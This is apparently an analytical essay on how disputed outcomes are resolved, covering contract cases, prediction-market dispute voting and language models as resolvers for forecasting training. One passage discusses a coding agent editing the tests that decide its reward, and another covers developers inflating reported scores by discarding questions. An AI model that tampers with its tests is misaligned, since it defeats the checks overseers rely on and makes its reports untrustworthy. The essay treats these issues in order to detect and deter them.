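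In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, Judge Walker (2003) held for a federal appeals court that three of the insurers had agreed to WilProp's terms. The attacks were one occurrence under WilProp's definition of "occurrence", so no jury was needed. Those insurers had only about 3% of the coverage. The Travelers form didn't define "occurrence", and the same court found the word ambiguous and left its meaning to a jury, according to GlobeSt's *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003). Pasich (2005) reported in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* that a jury found two occurrences under other insurers' policies in December 2004, which was worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein.

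The same morning was therefore one occurrence under one set of contracts and two under another, and the two rulings do not contradict each other. A training set could easily make them look contradictory if it left out the definitions and kept only the question "Was this one occurrence?", because one copy of the question would be labeled 1 and the other 0. The policy could then do no better than forecast how often each label appears.

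The case also shows how a court uses evidence of intent. Before the attack, Silverstein had a reason to want a broad definition of "occurrence", because that meant fewer occurrences, and each one carried its own deductible. After the attack, its interest reversed. Walker gave weight to the earlier interest, and to an August message from a Willis vice president saying that other insurers had signed on the basis of WilProp. Silverstein argued that the three insurers had agreed to follow whatever form Travelers settled on. The court refused to bind them to Travelers' final policy, because Travelers did not issue it until September 14, after the towers fell. By the same logic, a court might be wary of the bulletin that Polymarket wrote for the Strategy market after the dispute began.

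Reading ambiguous terms against their drafter would have hurt Travelers, which wrote its own form, and also Silverstein on the WilProp form, which Silverstein's broker had supplied.

### When the buyer controls the outcome

In both of those cases, the parties argued about events that neither could influence once the dispute began. Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, was different. J&J paid $3.4 billion in cash in 2019 and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the business reached ten milestones, a kind of deferred payment that lawyers call an earnout. After the sale, J&J controlled the engineers, the budget and the applications to the regulator, and each milestone the business reached would cost J&J money.

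The sellers saw the problem and negotiated protections. J&J had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones, and the agreement defined those efforts by J&J's usual practice for its own "priority medical device products". J&J also promised to take no action intended to avoid a payment. The second promise resembles the prevention doctrine, but the parties wrote it into the contract instead of leaving it to a judge.

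Justice LeGrow (2026) recounts in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* that within days of the closing, J&J made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete against a robot from its own joint venture, Verb. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare for the contest. iPlatform won, but J&J merged the two projects anyway, knowing this would delay iPlatform. The chief financial officer told the chief executive that the combined project's valuation improved once one considered the effect on the milestone payments. In April 2020 J&J wrote the milestones down to zero and booked a gain of about $984 million. It shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

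Fortis Advisors, which represented the sellers, won more than $1 billion at trial in 2024. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the award but threw out the part for the first milestone.

That milestone was worth $400 million if iPlatform obtained a "510(k) premarket notification" for certain operations by the end of 2021. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In August 2019 the FDA said that robots like iPlatform could no longer use this route for their first clearance. Novel devices could use a second route, called De Novo. The trial judge, Lori Will, found that the switch would have made little difference to iPlatform. J&J's own analysts had projected a delay of sixty days, and the schedule had five months to spare. She used the duty of good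 faith to treat a De Novo clearance as meeting the condition.

The Supreme Court disagreed. The parties had written "510(k)" into every regulatory milestone, though they could have added "or any successor or alternative pathway". The FDA had also warned Auris before the deal that 510(k) might not be available. In the court's view, good faith fills gaps left by events that nobody could have anticipated, "not developments that the parties simply failed to consider." LeGrow compared the case to an older one about a partnership agreement that barred competition in "Cellular Service". When the telecoms regulator later created a new class of wireless license, the court refused to extend the term to cover it.

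Will's reading fits the purpose of the deal better. The sellers wanted J&J to bring the robot to market, and the exact form of clearance seems like a detail. But the agreement also put the risk of changes at the FDA on the sellers, and a buyer that expects judges to add obligations later will offer a lower price. The two courts largely agreed on the facts but reached different answers on a $400 million condition. If a judge applied the Delaware approach to the flight-cancellation contracts, a trader could not assume that another tracker's count would be accepted once FlightAware's was gone, because any question writer can foresee that a source might disappear.

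The sellers kept their award for five later milestones. J&J argued that the agreement listed ten factors it could consider, including profitability, and that each of its decisions had a business reason. LeGrow rejected this argument because it would have left the word "priority" with no effect and allowed the avoidance J&J had promised not to engage in. The vague phrase was much easier to apply because J&J had only one comparable priority device, its own orthopaedic robot Velys, and had not put it through a contest, a merger or a change of regulatory strategy.

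Will had calculated damages by multiplying each missed payment by the probability of success the parties had estimated at the time of the merger. This gave $300 million for the first milestone (75% of $400 million) and $600 million for the other five (80% of $750 million), or $900 million in total. The appeal removed the $300 million for the first milestone. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, puts the final judgment at about $811 million. That sum also includes interest and a separate award for fraud. J&J had committed the fraud by describing another milestone as almost certain without disclosing that a patient had died in a related study.

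Delaware judges still apply the duty of good faith to buyers who interfere directly with an earnout target. Potter Anderson's *Recent Earnout Decisions by Delaware Courts Provide Implied Covenant Lessons* describes two cases in which judges let sellers pursue claims that buyers had failed to collect customers' payments, or had reduced revenue, to stay below an earnout threshold. The difference seems to be that no reasonable seller would have accepted such conduct, whereas a careful seller might well have bargained over the FDA's approval route.

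### Precise rules and open standards

Economists call agreements like these incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify the payment for every action in every possible state of the world, and nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The promise doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas, even though it looks complete.

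Some gaps in a contract are accidental, because people can't foresee everything. Others are sensible, because drafting takes time and a court may have no way to verify some facts. The parties may also leave a question open on purpose because somebody will be able to answer it better later. Traders in credit default swaps, for example, leave disputed cases to a committee.

A drafter who does address a contingency must decide how precisely to do so. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in a 1992 article on rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because its content is fixed in advance, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because somebody has to decide afterwards what was excessive. Rules generally take more work to write but less to apply, so Kaplow concluded that they make more sense for situations that come up often.

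The comparison is simple if the two give equally good answers. Let F be the cost of drafting and c the cost of applying the text to one case, with subscripts for the rule and the standard. The rule is cheaper when the number of cases, n, satisfies

$$n > \frac{F_{rule} - F_{standard}}{c_{standard} - c_{rule}}.$$

Suppose a rule takes ten hours to write and one minute to apply, while a standard takes one hour to write and ten minutes to apply. The rule takes 540 minutes longer to write but saves nine minutes per case, so it saves time overall after 60 cases.

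The J&J agreement used both a rule, "510(k)", and a standard, "commercially reasonable efforts". The rule gave a clear answer that arguably defeated the purpose of the deal. The standard let the court respond to conduct that nobody could have listed in advance, but applying it was very expensive. The case involved 1.5 million documents, 78 days of depositions and a ten-day trial with 32 witnesses.

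Under Kaplow's argument, the case for rules in training depends on the number of rulings rather than the number of rewards. FutureWorld computes about 2,000 rewards a day, but its four attempts at each question share one ruling. A question about a particular robot may never come up again, so a long list of rules for it might be used only once. A convention that covers the whole set of questions, such as "a sale counts on the day it happens, whenever the company discloses it", could be useful every day. This suggests writing careful rules for problems that many questions share and using a standard for the oddities of a single question.

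Language models strengthen the case for standards because they can apply a vague criterion in seconds. The main objection is then that two models, or the same model on two occasions, may produce different rulings.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that the designer of an AI system is in the same position as someone drafting a contract. A reward function is supposed to give the right reward for every action in every state, but the designer can't foresee every state, has limited time, and can't turn some goals into a signal a program can learn from. Wrong rewards are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

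Human contracts work in spite of their gaps because courts, customs and conscience supply the missing terms. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it. She expects that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke the vase, and she would probably feel bad about it. A robot rewarded the same way loses nothing by knocking the vase over.

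Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that an AI system would need to predict how a community would judge an action that its reward leaves out, and count a bad judgement against that action. They don't think a designer can simply program the right values in, because the right answer varies. If a robot is carrying boxes of urgent medical supplies, nobody would mind it breaking a vase in its way, unless perhaps the vase is a sacred object.

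*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of prompt and response. The prediction half of the remedy is far more feasible than it was in 2018, because language models have learned a great deal about social norms from human writing. Asked about the vase, almost any of them will answer that one should walk around it. But the reward's designer still has to turn that judgement into a penalty. If the reward counts only boxes, training makes attempts that move more boxes more likely, including those that break things on the way.

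In the economics of incomplete contracts, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, as when a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects everything else. The best contract therefore sometimes rewards the measurable part less. In training, a designer could similarly reduce the weight of an outcome that captures only some of what they want, though learning about the part it does capture would be slower.

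### Which tools carry over to training

The analogy is weakest on time and correction. Fortis sued in October 2020 and got its final judgment in January 2026, after an appeal had corrected the award. FutureWorld goes from question to update in about a day. If a label later turns out to be wrong, properly removing its effect means going back to a saved copy of the model and training again. The policy also usually gets only a number, while a court explains its decision, which can change how thousands of people draft their contracts.

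Even so, a resolver can use much of a court's approach to interpreting language. It can read the full criteria instead of the title, apply any definitions, and prefer a reading that gives every clause some effect. The policy should be given the same text. Trade usage is harder to apply fairly. A dataset can name a dictionary, much as the poultry contract pointed to federal regulations, but Friendly thought it unfair to hold a newcomer to an unfamiliar trade usage, and the same objection applies to scoring a policy by a convention that only the resolver knows. The policy may eventually infer the convention from its labels, after many misleading updates.

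Evidence of a question's intended meaning seems underused, though it is easy to keep. When a program generates a question from a news article, the article often provides that evidence. A developer could store the article and let the resolver consult it, as Walker consulted the negotiations over the binders. A statement of purpose would also work if somebody wrote it before the outcome was known.

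The rule that ambiguous terms are read against the drafter doesn't apply directly to forecasting questions. A contract dispute has two sides, but a forecast of 0.4 isn't clearly on either one, and the drafter is usually the developer or another model. The incentive the rule gives drafters to write clearly may be more useful than the rule itself. A developer who trains a question-writing model could create that incentive by lowering the model's reward whenever two resolvers disagree about one of its questions.

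A training program can also annul an ambiguous question, an option that courts mostly lack. Friendly had to decide for one side, even though he never settled what the buyer had meant. Annulling a question removes only one training example, though many annulments would skew the data, as FutureWorld's discarded questions do.

The duty of good faith has no real counterpart in outcome-based training. It exposes people and companies to possible penalties for conduct that the contract's text allows, and fear of those penalties affects their behaviour. A policy in training has only the obligations that its rewards and updates have instilled. A designer can add a second grader to penalise attempts that satisfy the criteria while defeating their purpose, but that grader also needs criteria, and these will have gaps too.

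The prevention doctrine matters for a model that can act on the condition being judged, such as a coding agent that can edit the tests that determine its reward. It is irrelevant to a model that forecasts the temperature in Dallas, because that model can't change the weather. The agent controls the event that decides its reward, as J&J controlled the event that decided the payment, although the agent gains if the condition appears to be met and J&J gained if it failed. The developer is in some ways better placed than Fortis was, because it has a complete log of the agent's actions from the start and doesn't have to sue to get it. A program can check the log for edits to the test files and refuse the reward if it finds any. For subtler interference, somebody would still have to judge what the agent was doing.

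To discourage tampering, a developer has to give it a lower reward than honest work would have received. The damages Will awarded put the sellers roughly where they would have been if J&J had behaved properly. Suppose a developer did the same for an agent that honestly passes 30% of its tasks, and gave each attempt that tampered with the tests a reward of 0.3. If the other attempts in its group also averaged 0.3, the tampering attempt would have an advantage of zero under GRPO, so the update would make tampering neither more nor less likely.

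## Who gives the ruling, and what they stand to gain

A judge in a contract case must not have a financial stake in the result, must give reasons, and can be overruled on appeal. Prediction markets and financial traders have built quicker and cheaper ways to rule on disputed outcomes, but each lacks some of these safeguards.

| | UMA vote (Polymarket) | Kalshi | Credit-default-swap committee | US court |
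|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Holders of a crypto token, with one vote per token | Its own staff, plus a committee for unclear cases | Up to ten dealers and five investors | A judge, sometimes with a jury |
| Time | About two hours, or four to six days after a dispute | Under a day in the Khamenei case | Usually days or weeks | Often years |
| Cost of a challenge | A bond, typically $750 | Little, unless the trader sues | Little | Legal fees, sometimes millions |
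| Expertise | None required | Knowledge of its own contracts | Daily trading in the same contracts | Law, with help from expert witnesses |
| Appeal | None, apart from occasional refunds | A lawsuit | Three outside reviewers if fewer than 80% agree | A higher court |
| Possible conflict | Voters may bet on the question | Fees, reputation and the cost of refunds | Members trade the swaps they rule on | Judges with a stake must step aside |

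### UMA's optimistic oracle

In crypto, an oracle is a service that supplies blockchain programs with facts about the outside world. UMA calls its oracle optimistic because it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody challenges it. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, puts the share of proposals that draw a challenge at about 1.5%. The process has six steps, which Polymarket and UMA's *FAQs* describe:

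1. A proposer names the winning outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750. The proposer gets the bond back with a small reward if the answer stands, and loses it if the answer is wrong or premature.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by putting up a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A first challenge opens a new round, with a new proposal, a new bond and another two hours.
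4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. They spend a day or two posting evidence and arguing on the chat service Discord.
5. The vote takes about 48 hours. Voters first submit their votes in a coded form that nobody else can read, and reveal them the next day. Each token that a voter has staked, meaning locked up in order to vote, counts as one vote. An answer wins if 65% of all staked tokens support it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the question goes into the next voting round.
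6. Everyone who voted for a losing answer, or didn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake. The winning voters share this money in proportion to their own stakes.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the contracts linking UMA to Polymarket's new version, explains that after the first challenge, the challenged proposal still goes to its own vote, but the result doesn't affect the market, which follows the latest round. UMA's voters could therefore decide that the first proposal was right while the market pays out on a different answer that nobody challenged in the second round.

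### Why voters try to guess the majority

UMA grades its voters by treating the winning answer as correct, since it has no separate record of the truth. It acknowledges that "voters are incentivized to vote with the majority."

Suppose a voter thinks the majority will choose Yes with probability m. Voting Yes then brings the penalty with probability 1 − m, and voting No with probability m, so Yes has the lower expected penalty whenever m is above one half, regardless of how likely Yes is to be true. A voter who is 90% sure that Zelensky wore a suit, but sees only a 30% chance that the majority will vote Yes, expects to lose 0.07% of their stake by voting Yes and 0.03% by voting No. The reward for winning favors the same vote, but it is small. Since 65% of the staked tokens must agree, the losing and absent voters hold at most 35%, and their penalties can add no more than about 0.054% to each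 winner's stake.

UMA defends this design with an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in New York without communicating might both go to Times Square at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. UMA expects the truth to be the focal point of a vote, because voters can't see one another's ballots but each can assume that the others have looked up the same facts.

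That is a reasonable assumption for the score of a football match. Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, argues that it fails for most disputes, because people seldom fight over a question with an obvious answer. A shared prejudice or misreading can also be a focal point, and then voters will agree on a wrong answer and have no reason to deviate. The first part of the objection is probably too broad, since UMA reports that many challenges concern proposals made before the event was over, and the right answer to those is usually plain. But that part does apply to disputes like the one over the suit, where everyone had seen the photographs.

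When the facts don't point to one answer, voters look for other signs of how the majority will vote. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for the financial magazine Barron's, describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a call. The price of Yes climbed as high as 96.5 cents, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the votes had announced a Yes on Discord. Polymarket then issued a clarification that credible reporting had reached no consensus. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No. The secret ballot doesn't prevent large voters from influencing others, since they can announce their own votes.

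Hochgürtel is mainly concerned with whether such votes qualify as arbitration, whose awards more than 170 jurisdictions will enforce under a 1958 treaty. Hochgürtel argues that they don't, even when they reach the right answer, because arbitrators must weigh reasons, while UMA's voters only have to predict one another. A developer collecting training data can check whether the reasoning in an arbitrator's written award is sound and apply it to the next question, but a token vote supplies only the answer and the size of the majority.

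### The bond, the penalty and the sums at stake

The typical bond doesn't grow with the size of the market. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" peace deal. That market was 460,000 times the size of the usual bond. A single position can also be far larger than the bond, as with the trader in the Strategy market who stood to collect about $200,000.

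A successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond, or $375, while an unsuccessful one loses $750. A person with no bet on the market should therefore challenge only if they are at least two-thirds sure of winning. A trader whose shares would be worth $10,000 more after a successful challenge should challenge even with a 7% chance of winning. The bond discourages disinterested people from correcting a mistake much more than it discourages traders from disputing a ruling that would cost them money.

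The penalty for voters has a similar weakness. In May 2026 an UMA token cost about 51 cents. A voter with 2 million of them, worth just over $1 million, would lose about $1,020 by voting with the minority once. If that voter also had a bet that paid $100,000 on a Yes ruling, voting Yes would be worth the penalty if it raised the chance of that ruling by a little over one percentage point. Most voters own far fewer tokens, and only the largest can affect the result much.

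UMA relies less on these penalties than on the value of the token. It says an attacker would need 65% of all tokens. Stakers have to wait a week before they can withdraw, so if the attacker passed a false ruling, the price would collapse before they could sell. Devor put the market value of all UMA tokens at roughly $46 million, so 65% would have cost about $30 million at the going price, and more once the buying pushed the price up. The token had lost 98% of its value since 2021, while the markets UMA settles had become much larger.

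The threat of a collapse in the token's value should deter a blatant lie, but this deterrent is weakest for ambiguous questions. If UMA's voters named the wrong winner of the Super Bowl, everyone would know, and Polymarket would presumably take its business elsewhere. If they instead chose whichever defensible reading of "agree" or "permanent" suited their bets, nobody could prove they were dishonest, and the token might keep its value.

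### Voters who had bets

Public blockchains record both UMA votes and Polymarket bets, so a reporter can check whether the same people made them. Two newsrooms did this in May 2026. For The Wall Street Journal, Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, traced UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises the results, reporting that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

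Devor took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over four months and used an AI coding tool to query the blockchain data. In 36 of the 50, some voters had live bets on the market they were ruling on, and in every case they voted in line with their bets.

Thirty-six out of 50 is 72%, far above the Journal's one in five. Chance can't explain the gap, because a random sample with that result would put the true share between about 58% and 83%. The two analyses probably counted different things. Devor looked only at markets that went to a vote, while the Journal's figure is for disputes, and the Journal may have used a stricter test for what counted as a stake. Both methods can miss people who vote from one wallet and bet from another, so the real figures could well be higher.

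The perfect match between votes and bets is weaker evidence of self-interested voting than it looks, because someone who honestly believes the answer is Yes will buy Yes shares and vote Yes. Voters may also bet after deciding how to vote, since trading continues during the vote and knowing how the large holders are leaning helps predict the result. A better test would take disputes in which most voters without bets favored one answer, and measure how often voters who had bet on the other answer voted against that majority.

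Polymarket's website calls UMA's token holders "an impartial arbiter", which is hard to reconcile with either analysis. Polymarket told Barron's that the penalties give voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold, and that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Lambur may be right about the count, but subtracting a voter's tokens from the total doesn't remove their influence on other voters, as the Trump–Xi vote showed. Polymarket's argument about penalties is weaker, since a voter in the minority loses at most a thousandth of their stake. The share of markets that go to a vote is low, but UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket markets in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

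Some voters defend betting on the questions they judge. The group UMA.rocks removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them, and told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest." The argument has some merit, because reading the rules of an obscure market closely takes hours, and people with money at stake are the most likely to spend them. Courts and arbitration bodies get the same expertise by paying people who have no stake, which costs more.

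### What Polymarket and UMA have changed

The main reform came before these investigations. In August 2025, UMA restricted proposals to approved addresses, initially 37 of them, although anyone can still challenge a proposal (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, 2025). Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to all. The restriction should reduce careless and premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes.

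The contracts that OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026 add more central control. Managers can change the bond and the length of the challenge window for individual questions, so a $345 million market no longer needs to have a $750 bond. A trusted resolver has to confirm each result before it counts, and a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve a market directly. These powers could stop a bad ruling, but they also make the outcome depend on a few people whom the auditors assume to be honest.

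Polymarket has moved some markets away from UMA. Contracts on whether a crypto price will rise or fall use an automatic price feed from Chainlink, another oracle provider, and Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA votes at all. The Paypers reports that a planned Polymarket token, POLY, might replace UMA in settling disputes, though Polymarket has not announced a launch date. If POLY also gives one vote per token and lets voters bet on the markets they decide, the conflict of interest will remain. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming.

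Polymarket has a legal reason to let outsiders decide. Chepkova explains that adopting UMA in 2022 strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the CFTC's reach. That argument would be harder to make if Polymarket ruled on every dispute itself. It has still sometimes overridden the effect of a vote. In one case it announced that UMA had got the answer wrong and refunded traders, but it refused to give refunds after the Ukraine mineral ruling.

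### An exchange that rules on its own markets

Kalshi doesn't need that argument because it is already a CFTC-registered exchange. According to Kota, its operations team checks each outcome against a source named in advance, such as a government statistic or a league's results, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. The company keeps the final say on all its markets. A spokesperson told Barron's that Kalshi avoids disputes by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios", though no contract can cover every scenario.

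The advantage of this arrangement is that traders know who is responsible for a ruling. A regulator oversees Kalshi, and traders can sue the company, as several have done. The committee's members also don't have to guess how anonymous strangers will vote. Kota's main reservations are that traders have to trust a single company and that a staff of reviewers can't easily keep up with thousands of markets.

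Kalshi earns fees from both sides of a market, so it shouldn't care which one wins, but it still has to consider its regulator, its future customers and the cost of refunds. Its ruling in the Khamenei market may have been correct under the contract, but Kalshi had also written the contract, chosen the settlement price and risked trouble with its regulator if traders profited from a death. The ruling would have been more convincing if it had come from an outside reviewer with no such risk.

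### Committees of traders with an outside review

A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults or has a similar "credit event". Thousands of these contracts can depend on one borrower, so it would be chaotic if each buyer and seller decided for themselves whether a credit event had occurred. Since 2009, regional determinations committees have made one ruling for the whole market.

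Each committee can have up to fifteen voting members, made up of ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five investors such as hedge funds and asset managers. A ruling that a credit event has occurred needs 80% of the votes, or twelve out of fifteen, so even if all ten dealers vote together, they need at least two investors. If the vote falls short of 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers, who hear arguments for both answers. Two of them can overturn a committee majority of up to 60%, but all three have to agree to overturn a larger one.

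Dealers still have a conflict of interest under this system. They get their seats because they trade the most swaps, and they can gain or lose a great deal of money on a ruling. But the rules allow for members' interests by making it difficult for one group to prevail. The committees also publish how each firm voted, so a bank that repeatedly voted to benefit its own positions would risk its reputation with the clients and rivals it trades with. In March 2012, the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece had triggered a credit event by forcing reluctant bondholders into a restructuring.

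UMA's 65% threshold is also a supermajority, but it is measured in tokens, and a few wallets can supply most of them. The committees give each firm one vote and reserve seats for both types of trader. They can also send a close question elsewhere, whereas UMA returns it to the same voters when they can't agree.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

The most valuable ruling on an AI outcome might have been whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under OpenAI's original arrangement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft's rights to the technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore end much of Microsoft's benefit from the contract by ruling that a very vague condition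 had been met. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had privately tied the term to about $100 billion in profits, which is much easier to measure but has little to do with the charter's definition.

In October 2025, the companies jointly announced a change of resolver: an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI, while OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the declaration. The announcement didn't name the experts, explain how the companies would choose them or give them a test to apply. An independent panel would have removed OpenAI's veto over the answer, but two honest experts could still have disagreed about what counted as "most economically valuable work".

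In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI's revenue-share payments now continue through 2030 whatever its technical progress, up to a total cap, so they no longer depend on a ruling about AGI. A fixed date and a cap are far easier to apply than a definition of AGI. Similarly, when the designers of a training program can't define an outcome well enough for anyone to judge, they can reward something easier to judge instead.

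### The developer as the resolver

In training, the developer usually does all of these jobs. In both *Future-as-Label* and FutureWorld, the same team designed the question generator, chose how to determine the answers, decided which questions to discard, and measured how much the policy had improved. The policy is trained on whatever label it receives, and nobody else has money at stake that would give them a reason to check it.

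Unlike a trader, who gains from a false ruling in their favor, a developer who wants an accurate forecaster is worse off when the labels are wrong. The developer's conflict of interest arises when it reports the results. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.200 on 500 test questions, and the developer discards 50 as too unclear to resolve. If the model's average on those 50 was 0.300, its reported score improves to 0.189 without any change in the model. The developer may have had a good reason to discard each question, but it also benefits from doing so, and readers seldom see the discarded questions.

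Turtel and colleagues (2025) took their rulings from a prediction market, which separates the two roles but means the labels carry the market's problems. Kota tested language models on 1,189 Kalshi questions and used Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers, so a model that disagreed with a ruling lost marks even if the ruling was wrong.

The best protection in the forecasting work so far is a second test on questions that someone else wrote and resolved, like the Metaculus test in *Future-as-Label*. A developer could go further and give a random sample of its own questions, including discarded ones, to outside reviewers who don't know what the model predicted.

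## Language models as resolvers

Developers who train forecasting models rarely resolve the questions by hand, because it takes too long. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) paid an expert forecaster to resolve questions carefully. Each question took 13 minutes on average, even with AI help, and the slowest took 55. At that rate, FutureWorld's 500 questions a day would need thirteen or fourteen full-time staff. The training set in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has about 50,000 questions, which would take one person more than five years.

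A language model can issue rulings for very little money. Kota puts the cost of a ruling from UMA's AI resolver at about half a cent, so 50,000 rulings would cost about $250.

Some training sets don't need a separate ruling. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a model turns a news article about a past event into a question, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister on 17 July 2025. The article supplies the answer, and a model only has to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Ye and colleagues rebuilt this method with 52,183 questions as a comparison for their own system, using a frozen model with 4 billion parameters as the checker. The method takes few resources, but each label depends on one article being right.

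### From search to ruling

When nobody has recorded the answer in advance, a resolver has to find it. The usual process has four steps:

1. The resolver gathers evidence. In Kota's experiments, a program sent the question to a search engine and collected up to ten sources, none dated later than the day after the market resolved. Bosse and colleagues' agents run their own searches and open the pages they find.
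2. It compares the evidence with the criteria. Bosse and colleagues' prompt tells the agent to read the criteria very literally, to try hard to find the source they name, and not to stop at a search snippet that suggests an answer.
3. It rules and gives reasons. The same prompt asks for an argument that would convince somebody who had just lost a lot of money on the question, followed by a list of the argument's weak points.
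4. If the evidence is too thin, it abstains or passes the question to another model or a person.

Many systems leave out the fourth step or allow only part of it. UMA's AI resolver can answer "Too Early". Kota's models had to choose yes or no and were prompted to use their best judgement if the evidence was ambiguous. Turtel and colleagues dropped questions from *Future-as-Label* when their resolver had low confidence, which is a form of abstention, but they had no second resolver to consult.

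### Four errors in a hundred

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch generated 1,499 yes-or-no questions in autumn 2025, on subjects including regulation, court cases, economic statistics and the diplomacy of the Gaza war. In January 2026, three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with a differently worded prompt, ruled on every question. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. The final count was 436 yes, 1,058 no and 5 annulments.

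The expert resolved a random sample of 100 of these questions, and the automatic rulings differed on four. Two of those rulings had yes and no reversed, one in each direction. The other two questions were ruled yes or no but should have been annulled.

Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9% instead of the plain 4%, because they start from the assumption that every error rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Updating that assumption on the sample gives the same average as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct ruling to the count:

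$$\frac{4+1}{100+2} \approx 0.049.$$

The 95% interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, or between 24 and 147 wrong rulings over all 1,499 questions. A sample of 100 is therefore too small to tell a very good resolver from a mediocre one. The estimate also relies on one expert's rulings being correct. And it applies to unusually clean questions, since other agents had already removed any that looked ambiguous or hard to resolve.

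The resolver did worst on annulments. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, all because the data was unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted the collection of one figure, and the sources allowed by the other two questions had never published the data needed. The resolver identified one of the three. By the same method of estimation, between 1.1% and 8.4% of all the questions (16 to 126) needed annulling, but the resolver annulled five.

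All five annulments came from Opus. The Gemini agents would have annulled no questions, which Bosse and colleagues attribute to their tendency to accept Google's search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date inside the window, and resolved the question on that basis. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right dates.

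The form that the agents had to fill in may have contributed. It required a ruling of true or false, and agents could report that a question needed annulling only in the list of possible weaknesses. A model that follows the form closely will rule true or false even on such a question and note the problem in that list, which does not affect the label.

Even the two Gemini copies with the same prompt gave different rulings on 70 questions (4.7%), and changing the prompt raised this to about 100. A developer who runs such a resolver once will therefore have a fair number of labels that a second run would reverse, even with the same model, criteria and event.

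### Accuracy by subject

Kota's test is larger, and its results are less favorable to the models. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each ruled on the 1,189 Kalshi questions using the same ten or fewer sources. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o, an older model, in the results tables, so it is unclear which one produced the figures.

Individually, the models agreed with Kalshi's rulings on 81.2% to 82.4% of questions. A majority vote reached 82.9%, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence reached 83.4%. A program that always answered no would have scored 59%. The weighted vote had these results in the categories with at least 20 questions:

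| Category | Questions | Accuracy of weighted vote | Questions on which the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% | 13.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 13.0% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 11.7% |
| World | 29 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
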